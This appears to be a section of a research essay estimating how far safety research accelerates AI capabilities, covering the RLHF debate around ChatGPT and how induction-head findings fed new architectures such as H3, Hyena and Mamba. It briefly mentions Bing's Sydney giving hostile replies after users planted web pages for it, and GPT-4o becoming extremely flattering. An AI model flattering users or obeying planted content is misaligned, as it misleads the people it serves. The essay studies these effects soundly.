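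A disposition finding may speed up capabilities more by making models more useful in research than by raising their benchmark scores. A model that honestly reports which experiments failed could save its users days of checking, even if its benchmark scores stayed the same. The laboratory could measure this benefit by giving comparable research projects to two groups of staff, one using the model trained with the finding and the other using the control model, and comparing how long each group takes to get results that hold up.

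## The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, and the two gave numerical estimates of how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. Their exchange is probably the most detailed public attempt to quantify how much alignment research speeds up capabilities.

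Most of their numbers describe the effect of releasing ChatGPT. RLHF accounts for only part of that effect, and the published papers on RLHF account for even less.

### How RLHF reached ChatGPT

Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could be done, partly because more ambitious alignment methods would need the same machinery. His first project at OpenAI went surprisingly well, but a mid-2017 prototype with language models did not seem worth scaling up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready to use in products.

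Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. For about 13,000 prompts they collected examples of good answers, and they fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

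P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the test-taking model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model trained on the examples.

A developer can stop after the imitation stage and have a usable product. Much of the dispute is about how much worse that product would have been than one trained with RLHF.

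### Christiano's case

Christiano thought that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well and developers had other rough methods for fixing the most obvious problems. In other words, he thought that g, the gain over what a laboratory would otherwise have done, was small. He expected RLHF to become more important as models improved, but he also thought that this would make other people more certain to develop it, so the delay τ would be short when g was large.

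Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without any help from the alignment team. Schulman was a specialist in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial obstacle.

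Christiano also had a general reason to expect safety research to speed up capabilities only a little. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to speed up capabilities, and adding people to a problem that many others are working on brings diminishing returns. Suppose 2% of AI researchers work on safety, and each contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a colleague who is trying to advance them. They would account for about 0.2% of progress. This is a sensible starting point for a typical finding, but it is much less informative about RLHF, which people were discussing because it had turned out to be unusually useful. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

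In a footnote he added long afterwards, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in 2017–2020 and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

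That guess covers one person's work, so it leaves out most of what Irving's team and the InstructGPT researchers did. It also includes work on training language models, which Christiano thought was a better target for critics than RLHF. We can't read it as an estimate for RLHF as a whole.

### Habryka's case

Habryka thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed a commercial bottleneck. Earlier chatbots had been hard to sell because companies couldn't stop them from saying controversial things. Supervised training could in principle have fixed this, but he expected good training data to be much harder to produce and the result harder to control.

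He estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Habryka also doubted that someone else would soon have done the same work. No other laboratory focused on capabilities had built an RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the interval at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

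But the other laboratories may have left RLHF alone because it wasn't yet worth much. Christiano said that OpenAI's alignment team had worked on it before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have worked on it once it mattered. Years of inactivity before a technique is valuable are weak evidence of how long laboratories would take to adopt it once it is. After ChatGPT, they all had an obvious example to copy, so nobody can observe how long they would have taken without one.

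Christiano also disputed the claim that RLHF was the only important difference. The underlying model had improved considerably between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try. Many of those users hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If so, much of the $10 billion would have arrived a little later, so he suggested asking how much money had come earlier than it otherwise would have, and how much earlier.

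### From dollars to weeks

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Christiano found a $10 billion effect on investment in OpenAI implausible, but Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, including what companies such as Google spend internally. Habryka guessed that this would total $200–500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano said he could probably agree with that.

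He then guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He didn't show his working, but a simple calculation gives similar numbers. The previous section assumed, for illustration, that 1% more compute speeds up research by 0.4%. If the same holds for investment, the time gained in a year is

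52 weeks × 0.4 × the proportional increase in investment,

which comes to 0.4 weeks for a 2% increase and about one week for 5%. An increase that lasts two years gains twice as much.

Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT sped up AI capabilities by 1–4 weeks overall, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly toward general intelligence than most AI investment does, and so would have three to five times as much effect per dollar. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher because he also expected the added investment to attract further investment, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

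The multiplier is the weakest part of this calculation. Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about it, and neither of them offered data on what the new money would buy. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from that number and from the unlikely but very bad outcomes, which are hard to check even afterwards.

The estimate of total investment is also uncertain. One commenter calculated that $50 billion at a single company would pay for about 55,000 people, at $300,000 per employee plus twice that for equipment. The largest technology companies had only 100,000–200,000 employees each, and the commenter thought $50 billion was more realistic for all the major companies together. A smaller total makes Habryka's $10 billion a larger proportional increase. If the industry invested $100 billion, the addition would be 10%, and the simple calculation would give about two weeks for one year. But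 a single product is less likely to attract an extra $10 billion to a smaller industry.

Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when reports described it as the fastest-growing consumer product in history. The increase was reasonable for the product as a whole, but the number of users doesn't show how many came because of RLHF.

Some of the acceleration may also be temporary. On the Dwarkesh Podcast later in 2023, Christiano said that if AI development slowed by a year now, perhaps half to two thirds of that delay would later disappear as researchers caught up on the easy improvements they had missed. By the same reasoning, a four-week speedup today may leave AI about 1.3 to 2 weeks ahead in the long run. His estimate of one to four weeks may already allow for this, so applying the discount to it could count the same effect twice.

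### Adding up causes

Christiano had another objection to the $10 billion figure. If ChatGPT had an effect that large, he argued, then so did the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the invention of the transformer, the release of GPT-3 and many other events. He thought these effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment.

Habryka tried to show that his figure was plausible. He guessed that investment could vary from year to year by about half of its total, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By these guesses, product success accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, of which ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20%.

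A reply in the thread corrected the arithmetic in his favour. The variances of independent causes add up, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it up or down by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². The effects mostly cancel out, so each can be large without making the total vary implausibly.

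If we redo Habryka's calculation this way, the standard deviation of investment is $100–250 billion, and products account for half of the variance. An effect of $10 billion then accounts for between 0.3% and 2% of the variance due to products. The most successful AI product of its time could easily have had such an effect. This removes Christiano's objection to the size of the number, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT had that effect.

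The causes Christiano listed aren't independent, either. The release of ChatGPT, for example, depended on the founding of OpenAI. When several causes are all necessary for an outcome, a counterfactual estimate credits each with the whole effect. Another commenter gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Their separate counterfactual effects add up to twice the company's value. Similarly, extra spending by Google may have required both the first RLHF experiments and executives who were ready to respond to a rival.

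Credits can also add up to less than the total effect. If either founder could have started the company alone, removing one makes no difference, so each gets zero credit. Similarly, two papers introduced inoculation prompting on the same day, so withholding one would have barely delayed the basic technique, and each gets almost no credit for it.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A researcher deciding whether to publish a paper should compare the worlds with and without it, and needn't divide credit for the speedup with anyone. A funder estimating the spillover from its whole programme should compare the worlds with and without all the work it funded, because adding up the estimates for individual papers could give a total several times too high or too low.

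### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

The cleanest published comparison comes from InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 73.4% of the time over those of a model the same size trained only to imitate examples. They preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt containing examples.

These results make it hard to dismiss the later stages of RLHF, but a win rate measures how often people prefer an answer, not by how much. A model that is slightly better on almost every prompt can win nearly every comparison. The comparison was also uneven, because InstructGPT used the rankings on 33,000 prompts as well as the original examples. A company without RLHF could have spent the money for those rankings on more examples, or on selecting and editing its model's best answers. Its product would probably have come closer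 to InstructGPT than the imitation model did.

Other substitutes for RLHF could have done much worse than imitation. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks written as instructions. These models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the imitation model. The collections contain many tasks whose answers are easy to mark, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. So the quality of the next-best method depended heavily on having examples of what customers wanted, which OpenAI had but most academic groups lacked.

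At least one observer recognised the commercial interest at the time. The short post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters had matched one with 175 billion. The contractors did prefer the small InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. But that comparison includes the effect of the imitation stage as well as that of RLHF, as did the large compute-equivalent gains in the previous section.

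Christiano relied on a comparison between two models that OpenAI sold. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the model outputs that reviewers rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano thought the difference in quality was real but modest. One commenter, who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 but a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had tried to get interesting dialogue out of 002 with little success, and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

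These impressions don't isolate the effect of RLHF. The original GPT-3 and 002 had different base models, so the big improvement may have come from better pretraining. OpenAI may also have used different data for 003. And because OpenAI used human ratings to choose the training outputs for 002, the model shows how well a laboratory can do without the reinforcement learning stage, but not without human feedback. If the alignment team's research helped persuade OpenAI to collect those ratings, it also deserves some credit for the quality of 002. The comparison may therefore make RLHF look less important than it was.

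In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, that soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka saw this as strong evidence in the dispute. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with supervised learning on chat transcripts instead of RLHF. If so, Sydney tested the next-best alternative to RLHF, and Habryka considered the result economically unviable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

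His argument corrects a weakness in Christiano's comparison, which averages over ordinary tasks and so hardly reflects a chatbot's worst replies. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about those replies. A commenter suggested that RLHF might help only modestly to produce good answers but much more to prevent bad ones.

Sydney is weak evidence about the next-best method, however. Outsiders had to guess how it was trained. It could also search the web, and some users deliberately planted pages for it to find. In another reply, a commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though both lacked the reinforcement learning stage. That suggests Microsoft had done supervised training badly. Habryka thought this was plausible but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would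 still leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT.

In a better-informed account on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2024), Schulman later said that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". OpenAI made those versions with the tools from its main reinforcement learning effort, so erratic behaviour is not a reliable sign that a developer skipped RLHF.

The interviewer also asked Schulman whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. He thought that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have got fairly close. They would have needed several rounds of training in which people edited the model's own outputs, rather than one round on human-written answers. He said this process looks a bit more like reinforcement learning and would have been "non-trivial". He added that the chat format had helped by giving the people who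 produced the training data a clearer idea of how a helpful assistant should behave. An earlier OpenAI model, trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions, would have come decently close to ChatGPT with a chat interface, but it was worse at recognising its own limits.

Schulman was describing, with hindsight, something nobody tried. Still, his account supports Christiano's view of how good a substitute could eventually have been and Habryka's view of how much trouble it would have taken. If a competent team would have needed several extra months, RLHF's main contribution was to save that time. Habryka's figure of at least half of ChatGPT's impact seems too high for the reinforcement learning stage alone, but it is easier to defend if RLHF includes every use of human ratings in training.

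### Replaceable or harmful

One commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or was harmful, because it sped up capabilities.

Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if somebody else would have done it later, and he thought this was the main effect of work in most of science and engineering. He also argued that even if the RLHF work did speed up capabilities, its critics would still have to weigh that harm against the benefits. In the formula used here, replaceable work has a finite τ, and its uplift is zero only if τ, q or g is zero. Christiano took the same view on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he described his contribution to RLHF as "mostly a case of acceleration".

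That answer also limits what he can claim, because anyone who accepts that research mainly makes things happen sooner has to count how much it speeds up capabilities as well as safety. Habryka complained that in earlier conversations people had defended RLHF research as important work that might otherwise not happen, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was bound to happen. A researcher who credits a paper with advancing safety by two years can't assume, when estimating its effect on capabilities, that others would have found the same result a month later.

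The same delay can have very different effects on safety and on capabilities, however, because the months saved may come when the technique has little commercial value. Suppose the alignment team had RLHF working in 2019, and the technique sped up capabilities by 2%, but only from the start of 2022, when models were good enough to sell. If others would have developed it by the middle of 2021, the team gave safety researchers two years of extra experience without speeding up capabilities. If others would have taken a year longer, until the middle of 2022, the team's work sped up capabilities for six months, an uplift of 0.12 months, or nearly four days.

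Christiano gave roughly this defence when he said that OpenAI had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially. He also acknowledged the good objection that most of the alignment research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3 and only started working later. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. So the early start helped safety research less than he had hoped, and the team might have done better to work on other problems and wait for someone else to develop RLHF.

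By the time of the interview, Christiano thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though he wasn't sure. He considered it much less harmful than speeding up AI in general, since it had also led governments and the public to start preparing. That judgement concerns the value of an earlier public reaction and doesn't change the estimate of how many weeks of progress ChatGPT added.

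### Research and publication

Christiano and Habryka were estimating the effects of doing research and releasing a product, not the marginal capability uplift of a publication. OpenAI's own staff developed RLHF, so the company could have released ChatGPT without publishing any papers on the method. For OpenAI, p was 1, and almost none of the weeks attributed to ChatGPT were due to publication.

The table separates the quantities. Habryka's range for RLHF comes from applying his minimum share of one half to his estimate for ChatGPT.

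| Removed from history | Christiano's estimate | Habryka's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF in ChatGPT, with the best substitute in its place | Small, no figure given | At least 4–8 weeks |
| Christiano's own work in 2017–2020 | A few days | No figure given |
| The published papers on RLHF | No figure given | No figure given |

We would have to look at the other laboratories to fill in the last row. Some could have learned the method without any papers, since Irving had taken his experience to DeepMind and Anthropic's staff had brought theirs from OpenAI. The papers probably did save others time. Ouyang and colleagues described their data, the training of their reward model and many of their mistakes in detail, and ChatGPT's success gave every competitor a reason to read their paper. A competitor that caught up sooner may also have pushed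 OpenAI to move faster, so the papers could have affected OpenAI indirectly even though it learned nothing from them.

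## From induction heads to new architectures

The dispute over RLHF offers little evidence about the effect of publication, but Anthropic's study of induction heads, a small mechanism inside language models, offers more. The company published the study in March 2022 as part of its safety research. Within a year, two papers from a group centred on Stanford had credited it and proposed new designs for language models. These researchers didn't work at Anthropic, so the influence probably passed through published work, and their papers show some of what the study contributed.

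Induction heads help explain what models can do, so the original result isn't a disposition finding. The case is relevant because it is unusually well documented and led to an argument that research on a model's values speeds up capabilities less than research on how networks work in general.

### What induction heads do

Most language models are transformers, a design built around attention. An attention head compares each token with the ones before it and copies information from those that match best. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head makes "sat" a more likely next word.

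This takes two heads in different layers. The first head adds a record of the previous token to each token, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". When "cat" appears again, the second head finds the token with that record, "sat", and copies it. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so it doesn't depend on phrases the model has memorised.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same point as a sharp improvement in in-context learning, and architecture changes that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement occurred. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small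 models built only from attention. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational.

Later work supports part of this. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

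### Three new designs

Attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. A state space model instead carries forward a summary of fixed size:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the summary, yᵢ is the output, and the model learns A, B, C and D in training. The computation grows almost in proportion to the text's length, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language.

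In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two small tests. In the induction head task, a special marker appears in a random sequence, and when it appears again the model must recall the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees several pairs and must recall the partner of the last token, so the correct continuation of "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" is 2. The table shows the accuracy of two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), alongside attention and the new design, H3.

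| Task | Chance | S4D | GSS | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing designs were poor at remembering what followed a particular token and at comparing tokens across a sequence. H3 combines two state space models to do both. The first shifts its memory by one position at each step, making the previous token available alongside the current one. When the token 2 follows "a", a multiplication passes the 2 to the second state space model, which stores it. When "a" appears again, another multiplication outputs the 2. This works much like the pair of attention heads Olsson and colleagues had described.

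Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3. It replaced H3's state space models with long filters generated by a small neural network, and allowed more rounds of multiplication. At 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted text about as well as a transformer while using about 20% less training compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2, though the model was far smaller than any commercial model.

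The third design, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), addressed a different weakness. Earlier state space models applied the same A, B and C at every position, so they couldn't store or ignore a token based on its content. Mamba calculates several of these quantities from the current token. Gu and Dao report that their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size. Dao also worked on H3 and Hyena, so the three designs don't come from independent groups.

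### How strong the evidence of influence is

A citation is the weakest sign of influence, because researchers also cite background reading and competing work. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites Olsson and colleagues, but its subject is how the heads form during training. An explicit acknowledgement that a specific idea came from the earlier work is better evidence, and confirmation from the authors is better still. Evidence that a design choice depended on the result would directly help estimate the uplift, but the result affects the frontier only if a leading model uses the design.

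| Evidence | H3 | Hyena | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the induction-head paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credits it with something specific | Choice of tests, and part of the design | Choice of tests | One of two motivating tasks |
| Authors have confirmed the influence | Reportedly | Reportedly | No report |
| A design choice depended on it | Probably in part | Mostly through H3 | Doubtful |
| A leading model uses the design | None known | None known | Some large open models use a successor |

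*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post from September 2023, brought H3 to the attention of many safety researchers. It supports its claim that interpretability research influenced H3 with two quotations, both weaker than they look. The first, from H3's appendix, introduces a sketch of how attention can solve associative recall and doesn't describe H3 itself. Better evidence appears elsewhere in the appendix, where Fu and colleagues write that research on the mechanisms of transformers informed H3's design and their choice of tests.

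The post shortens the second quotation, which is about Hyena. In their announcement, Poli and colleagues wrote that Hyena "would not have been possible without" eight earlier works. These include H3, and only three concern the inner workings of networks. If all eight were necessary, each would get full credit for Hyena, like the two founders in the RLHF discussion. Such an acknowledgement can't show how much later Hyena would have appeared if any one of them had been missing.

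In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan say that the induction-head work was a core motivation for two recent capability papers, evidently H3 and Hyena, and that the papers' authors confirmed this. But researchers motivated by a result might have done the same work without it.

Much of what was needed to design H3 was available elsewhere. Fu and colleagues trace the associative recall test to a 2016 paper, and they took the multiplications from linear attention, which approximates ordinary attention with less compute. Still, associative recall alone might not have led them to the same design. GSS's score of 78% on that test looks like a moderate weakness, whereas its near-chance score on the newer induction head task made the fault much harder to miss.

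The comparison on real text gives some idea of how useful the resulting design was. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on the same data and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
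|---|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3's perplexity was 12.5% lower than GSS's. With two attention layers in each model, the advantage shrank to 1%, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. Attention layers can do the recall that H3 was built for, so a developer willing to keep a couple of them would have gained little from the new design. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the GSS researchers had already combined their layers with attention. The induction-head result therefore mattered much less for building a hybrid than for building a model without attention.

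The more useful product of the research may have been a quick way to test designs. Poli and colleagues credit their breakthrough to "scaling down the problem" to tasks that run in a few minutes. Designs that did better on these tasks also tended to do better on ordinary text, so the researchers could discard poor ones without an expensive training run. A disposition finding could speed up capabilities work in the same way if it gave developers a quick test on small models that predicted how a large one would behave.

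The link from induction heads to Mamba is weaker. Gu and Dao use the induction head task to explain why a model should treat tokens differently according to their content, though they also make this point with selective copying, in which a model must repeat some tokens and skip the filler between them. Two of the three earlier methods they name as closest to their own date from 2016 and 2017, well before anyone had described induction heads. But Mamba borrows part of its layer design from H3, so Anthropic's work may have contributed indirectly.

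### Whether the designs reached leading models

The 2023 case study judged that H3 and Hyena would probably not shorten AI timelines much, because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. A commenter agreed, saying that other researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that none of those advances had contributed to the best models.

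That judgement has held up well for models without attention, but it now looks too confident for hybrids. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear used a form of linear attention in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth, and Alibaba kept this approach for Qwen3.5 in 2026. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0 combined attention with Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba. But the Chinese company MiniMax, which used linear attention in its M1 model, went back to full attention in M2. Outsiders can't tell whether the leading closed models use anything similar, because their developers don't disclose enough about the architectures.

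These hybrids are related to H3, but their existence is weak evidence that publishing the induction-head result sped up capabilities. Researchers combined state space layers with attention before H3. The linear attention in the Qwen and Kimi models combines a gating method from Mamba-2 with an update rule that other researchers proposed in early 2021, before Anthropic's first paper on induction heads. If Anthropic had published nothing, hybrids of some kind would very probably still exist. They might have arrived somewhat later or worked slightly less well, but we can't tell from the papers how much later or how much worse.

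### Three routes to capabilities

Hobbhahn and Chan asked when researchers should publish mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. They describe three ways it could speed up capabilities.

The first is direct insight, where work to make a network easier to understand also makes it more capable. They knew of no case of this. The second is indirect, where a finding gives someone else an idea for a better model, as happened with H3. The third is support for capabilities work. For example, a tool that reliably detected whether a network had learned a concept could let developers adjust their training and check the result much faster.

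They thought interpretability had so far led to very few capability gains, but they didn't find this especially reassuring. Most capability advances had come from broad ideas and trial and error, perhaps because interpretability was still too immature to help. As it becomes more useful for safety, it will probably become more useful for capabilities too. A commenter on a related post, recounting a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, added that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so developers may look harder for ideas in interpretability. This means q could rise even if the findings don't improve.

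They also expect most findings to have little effect and a few to have a very large one, so a record of harmless publications is only weak evidence that the next will be harmless. If one paper in fifty had a serious effect, five in a row would be harmless about 90% of the time.

Their proposal is to choose the audience according to the risk. From the smallest audience to the largest, the options are:

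- a private document or preprint for a few trusted people
- a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where many readers care about safety
- a public preprint
- a paper at a major conference

Where a finding is published doesn't reliably predict how many people will see it, because a popular social media thread can bring a forum post a far larger audience than a conference paper gets. Hobbhahn and Chan consider basic insights into how networks work the riskiest to publish, because they can change architectures or training. They see less risk in methods for detecting what a network represents, and very little in another example of a known mechanism. They recommend caution in doubtful cases because nobody can withdraw an idea once it is public.

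Limiting the audience makes no difference to a laboratory that already has the result, as Anthropic did with induction heads, or to one whose staff are among the trusted readers. Sharing the result only with a small group that includes staff at several leading laboratories might prevent hardly any uplift at the frontier, while keeping the result from academics and smaller developers.

### Disagreement about secrecy

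Hobbhahn and Chan asked other researchers for their views, including Neel Nanda, a co-author of the induction-head paper. Nanda thought that choosing what to study matters more than deciding whether to publish, and that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He was concerned about papers that directly help capabilities researchers, and named induction heads as an example, but he thought trying to track every indirect effect would paralyse the field. He would accept the spillover from a better understanding of some central problems, because he thought interpretability was crucial to making AI safe.

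Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, questioned whether interpretability was the right category to single out. He pointed out that basic research of any kind can help capabilities, while many methods that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse. He thought RLHF deserved at least as much scrutiny. Like Nanda, he thought researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. A contributor who signed as Richard thought that almost all interpretability research should be public and that people had far more important things to worry about. Another contributor, Lucius, thought the field was harmless only because its researchers understood so little. He expected that the understanding needed to detect deception would also make large capability gains possible.

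Some of the disagreement concerns the small number of safety researchers. One commenter argued that because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities, publication greatly helps the relative progress of safety. In the discussion of H3, another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, because most people who can use a published insight are trying to improve capabilities. The number of researchers in each group isn't enough to support either argument, because uplift also depends on how useful the finding is to them, such as whether it solves a problem they were stuck on.

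In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for keeping some interpretability results private. He supports interpretability research, and guessed in 2023 that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if it ever became good enough to matter for safety, it would produce serious capability improvements first, and researchers would need to stop publishing before then. He accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. He wanted a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance the most capable systems. He thought it much more urgent to stop publishing direct capabilities research.

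In reply, a commenter argued that Soares was treating interpretability mainly as a search for insights, when much of its value would come from tools. Tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes, as happened with the software libraries used to train neural networks. A closed group would lose most of that. The commenter would prefer a world in which capabilities were six months further ahead after five years, but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. That means accepting capability progress about 10% faster, a far larger speedup than any plausible estimate for a single paper.

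The two positions can be partly reconciled, because tools for inspecting models need many users, unlike new ideas for architectures. But the third of Hobbhahn and Chan's routes involves tools, so opening them to everyone also carries a risk. The reply also concedes that capabilities progress would probably speed up, and defends publication on the grounds that the safety benefit is large enough to justify it.

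### Has interpretability had almost no spillover?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts gives examples of interpretability improving capabilities, which conflict with the view that it has done very little for them. He credits interpretability with a leading image classifier in 2013, better state space models after the discovery of induction heads, better control over language models' internal states, and improvements to image models. He also credits careful study of attention and of how transformers represent word order with fundamental improvements, including some that helped make today's long context windows possible.

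Potts counts informal analysis and intuition as interpretability if they help explain how a network behaves. Hobbhahn and Chan were discussing only attempts to reverse-engineer particular networks, which is much narrower, so both can be right. H3 is among the clearest of the few examples that fit the narrow definition, but many fit the broad one, including some improvements that are in widespread use.

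Potts was also answering critics who think interpretability is useless, so he had a reason to emphasise its successes, and safety researchers who defend publication have a reason to play them down. His examples show that analysis preceded an improvement, but not how long developers would have taken to find it by trial and error. In several cases the total effect may be large but the uplift small, because developers would soon have found the improvement anyway.

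The short record of narrow interpretability is a poor guide to disposition findings, which mostly come from training models and observing what they do. A developer can use these findings without waiting for interpretability to mature. This work is closer to the informal analysis Potts describes. His example is sycophancy in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering in 2025. He writes that people detected the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing its later training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody relied on understanding a mechanism inside the network.

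### Does research on values spill over less?

In the discussion of H3, one commenter argued that safety researchers should study the values of models instead of networks in general. The commenter reasoned that capabilities are easier to improve than alignment, so broad research will mostly lead to capability improvements, while research confined to values should produce results useful mainly for alignment. The commenter contrasted Anthropic's work on transformers, which had inspired H3, with a project on a model's values that had produced activation additions, a way to steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal state.

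Two projects are very little evidence, especially when the commenter already knew how both had turned out. Another participant pointed out that a separate steering method, developed at about the same time, had drawn on general research into a network trained on the board game Othello, so broad research can produce alignment methods too. In a further reply, a participant questioned the reasoning because the uplift from broad research could be smaller if capabilities are easy to improve. One more way to improve capabilities may add very little when there are already many, while a working alignment method could be extremely valuable when there are hardly any.

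The argument also wrongly assumes that the subject of the research determines how its methods can be used. Researchers may develop activation additions to study values, but a developer could try the same technique to make a model more persistent or more careful with code. Inoculation prompting and RLHF are similarly general. A commenter on Soares's post went further, arguing that the ability to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability. This isn't always true, since a developer can steer a model towards refusing work, but it applies to many methods that make a model do what its user wants.

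The argument is stronger when a disposition finding concerns a choice between actions that take equal skill, in a situation that rarely comes up in paid work, such as Tice and colleagues' question about an AI designing its successor. A method that affects only such choices doesn't make a model better at programming, and Tice and colleagues found no capability gain from theirs. The argument is also stronger if the method works only for the value in question and somewhat reduces performance, because a developer then has no commercial reason to adapt it.

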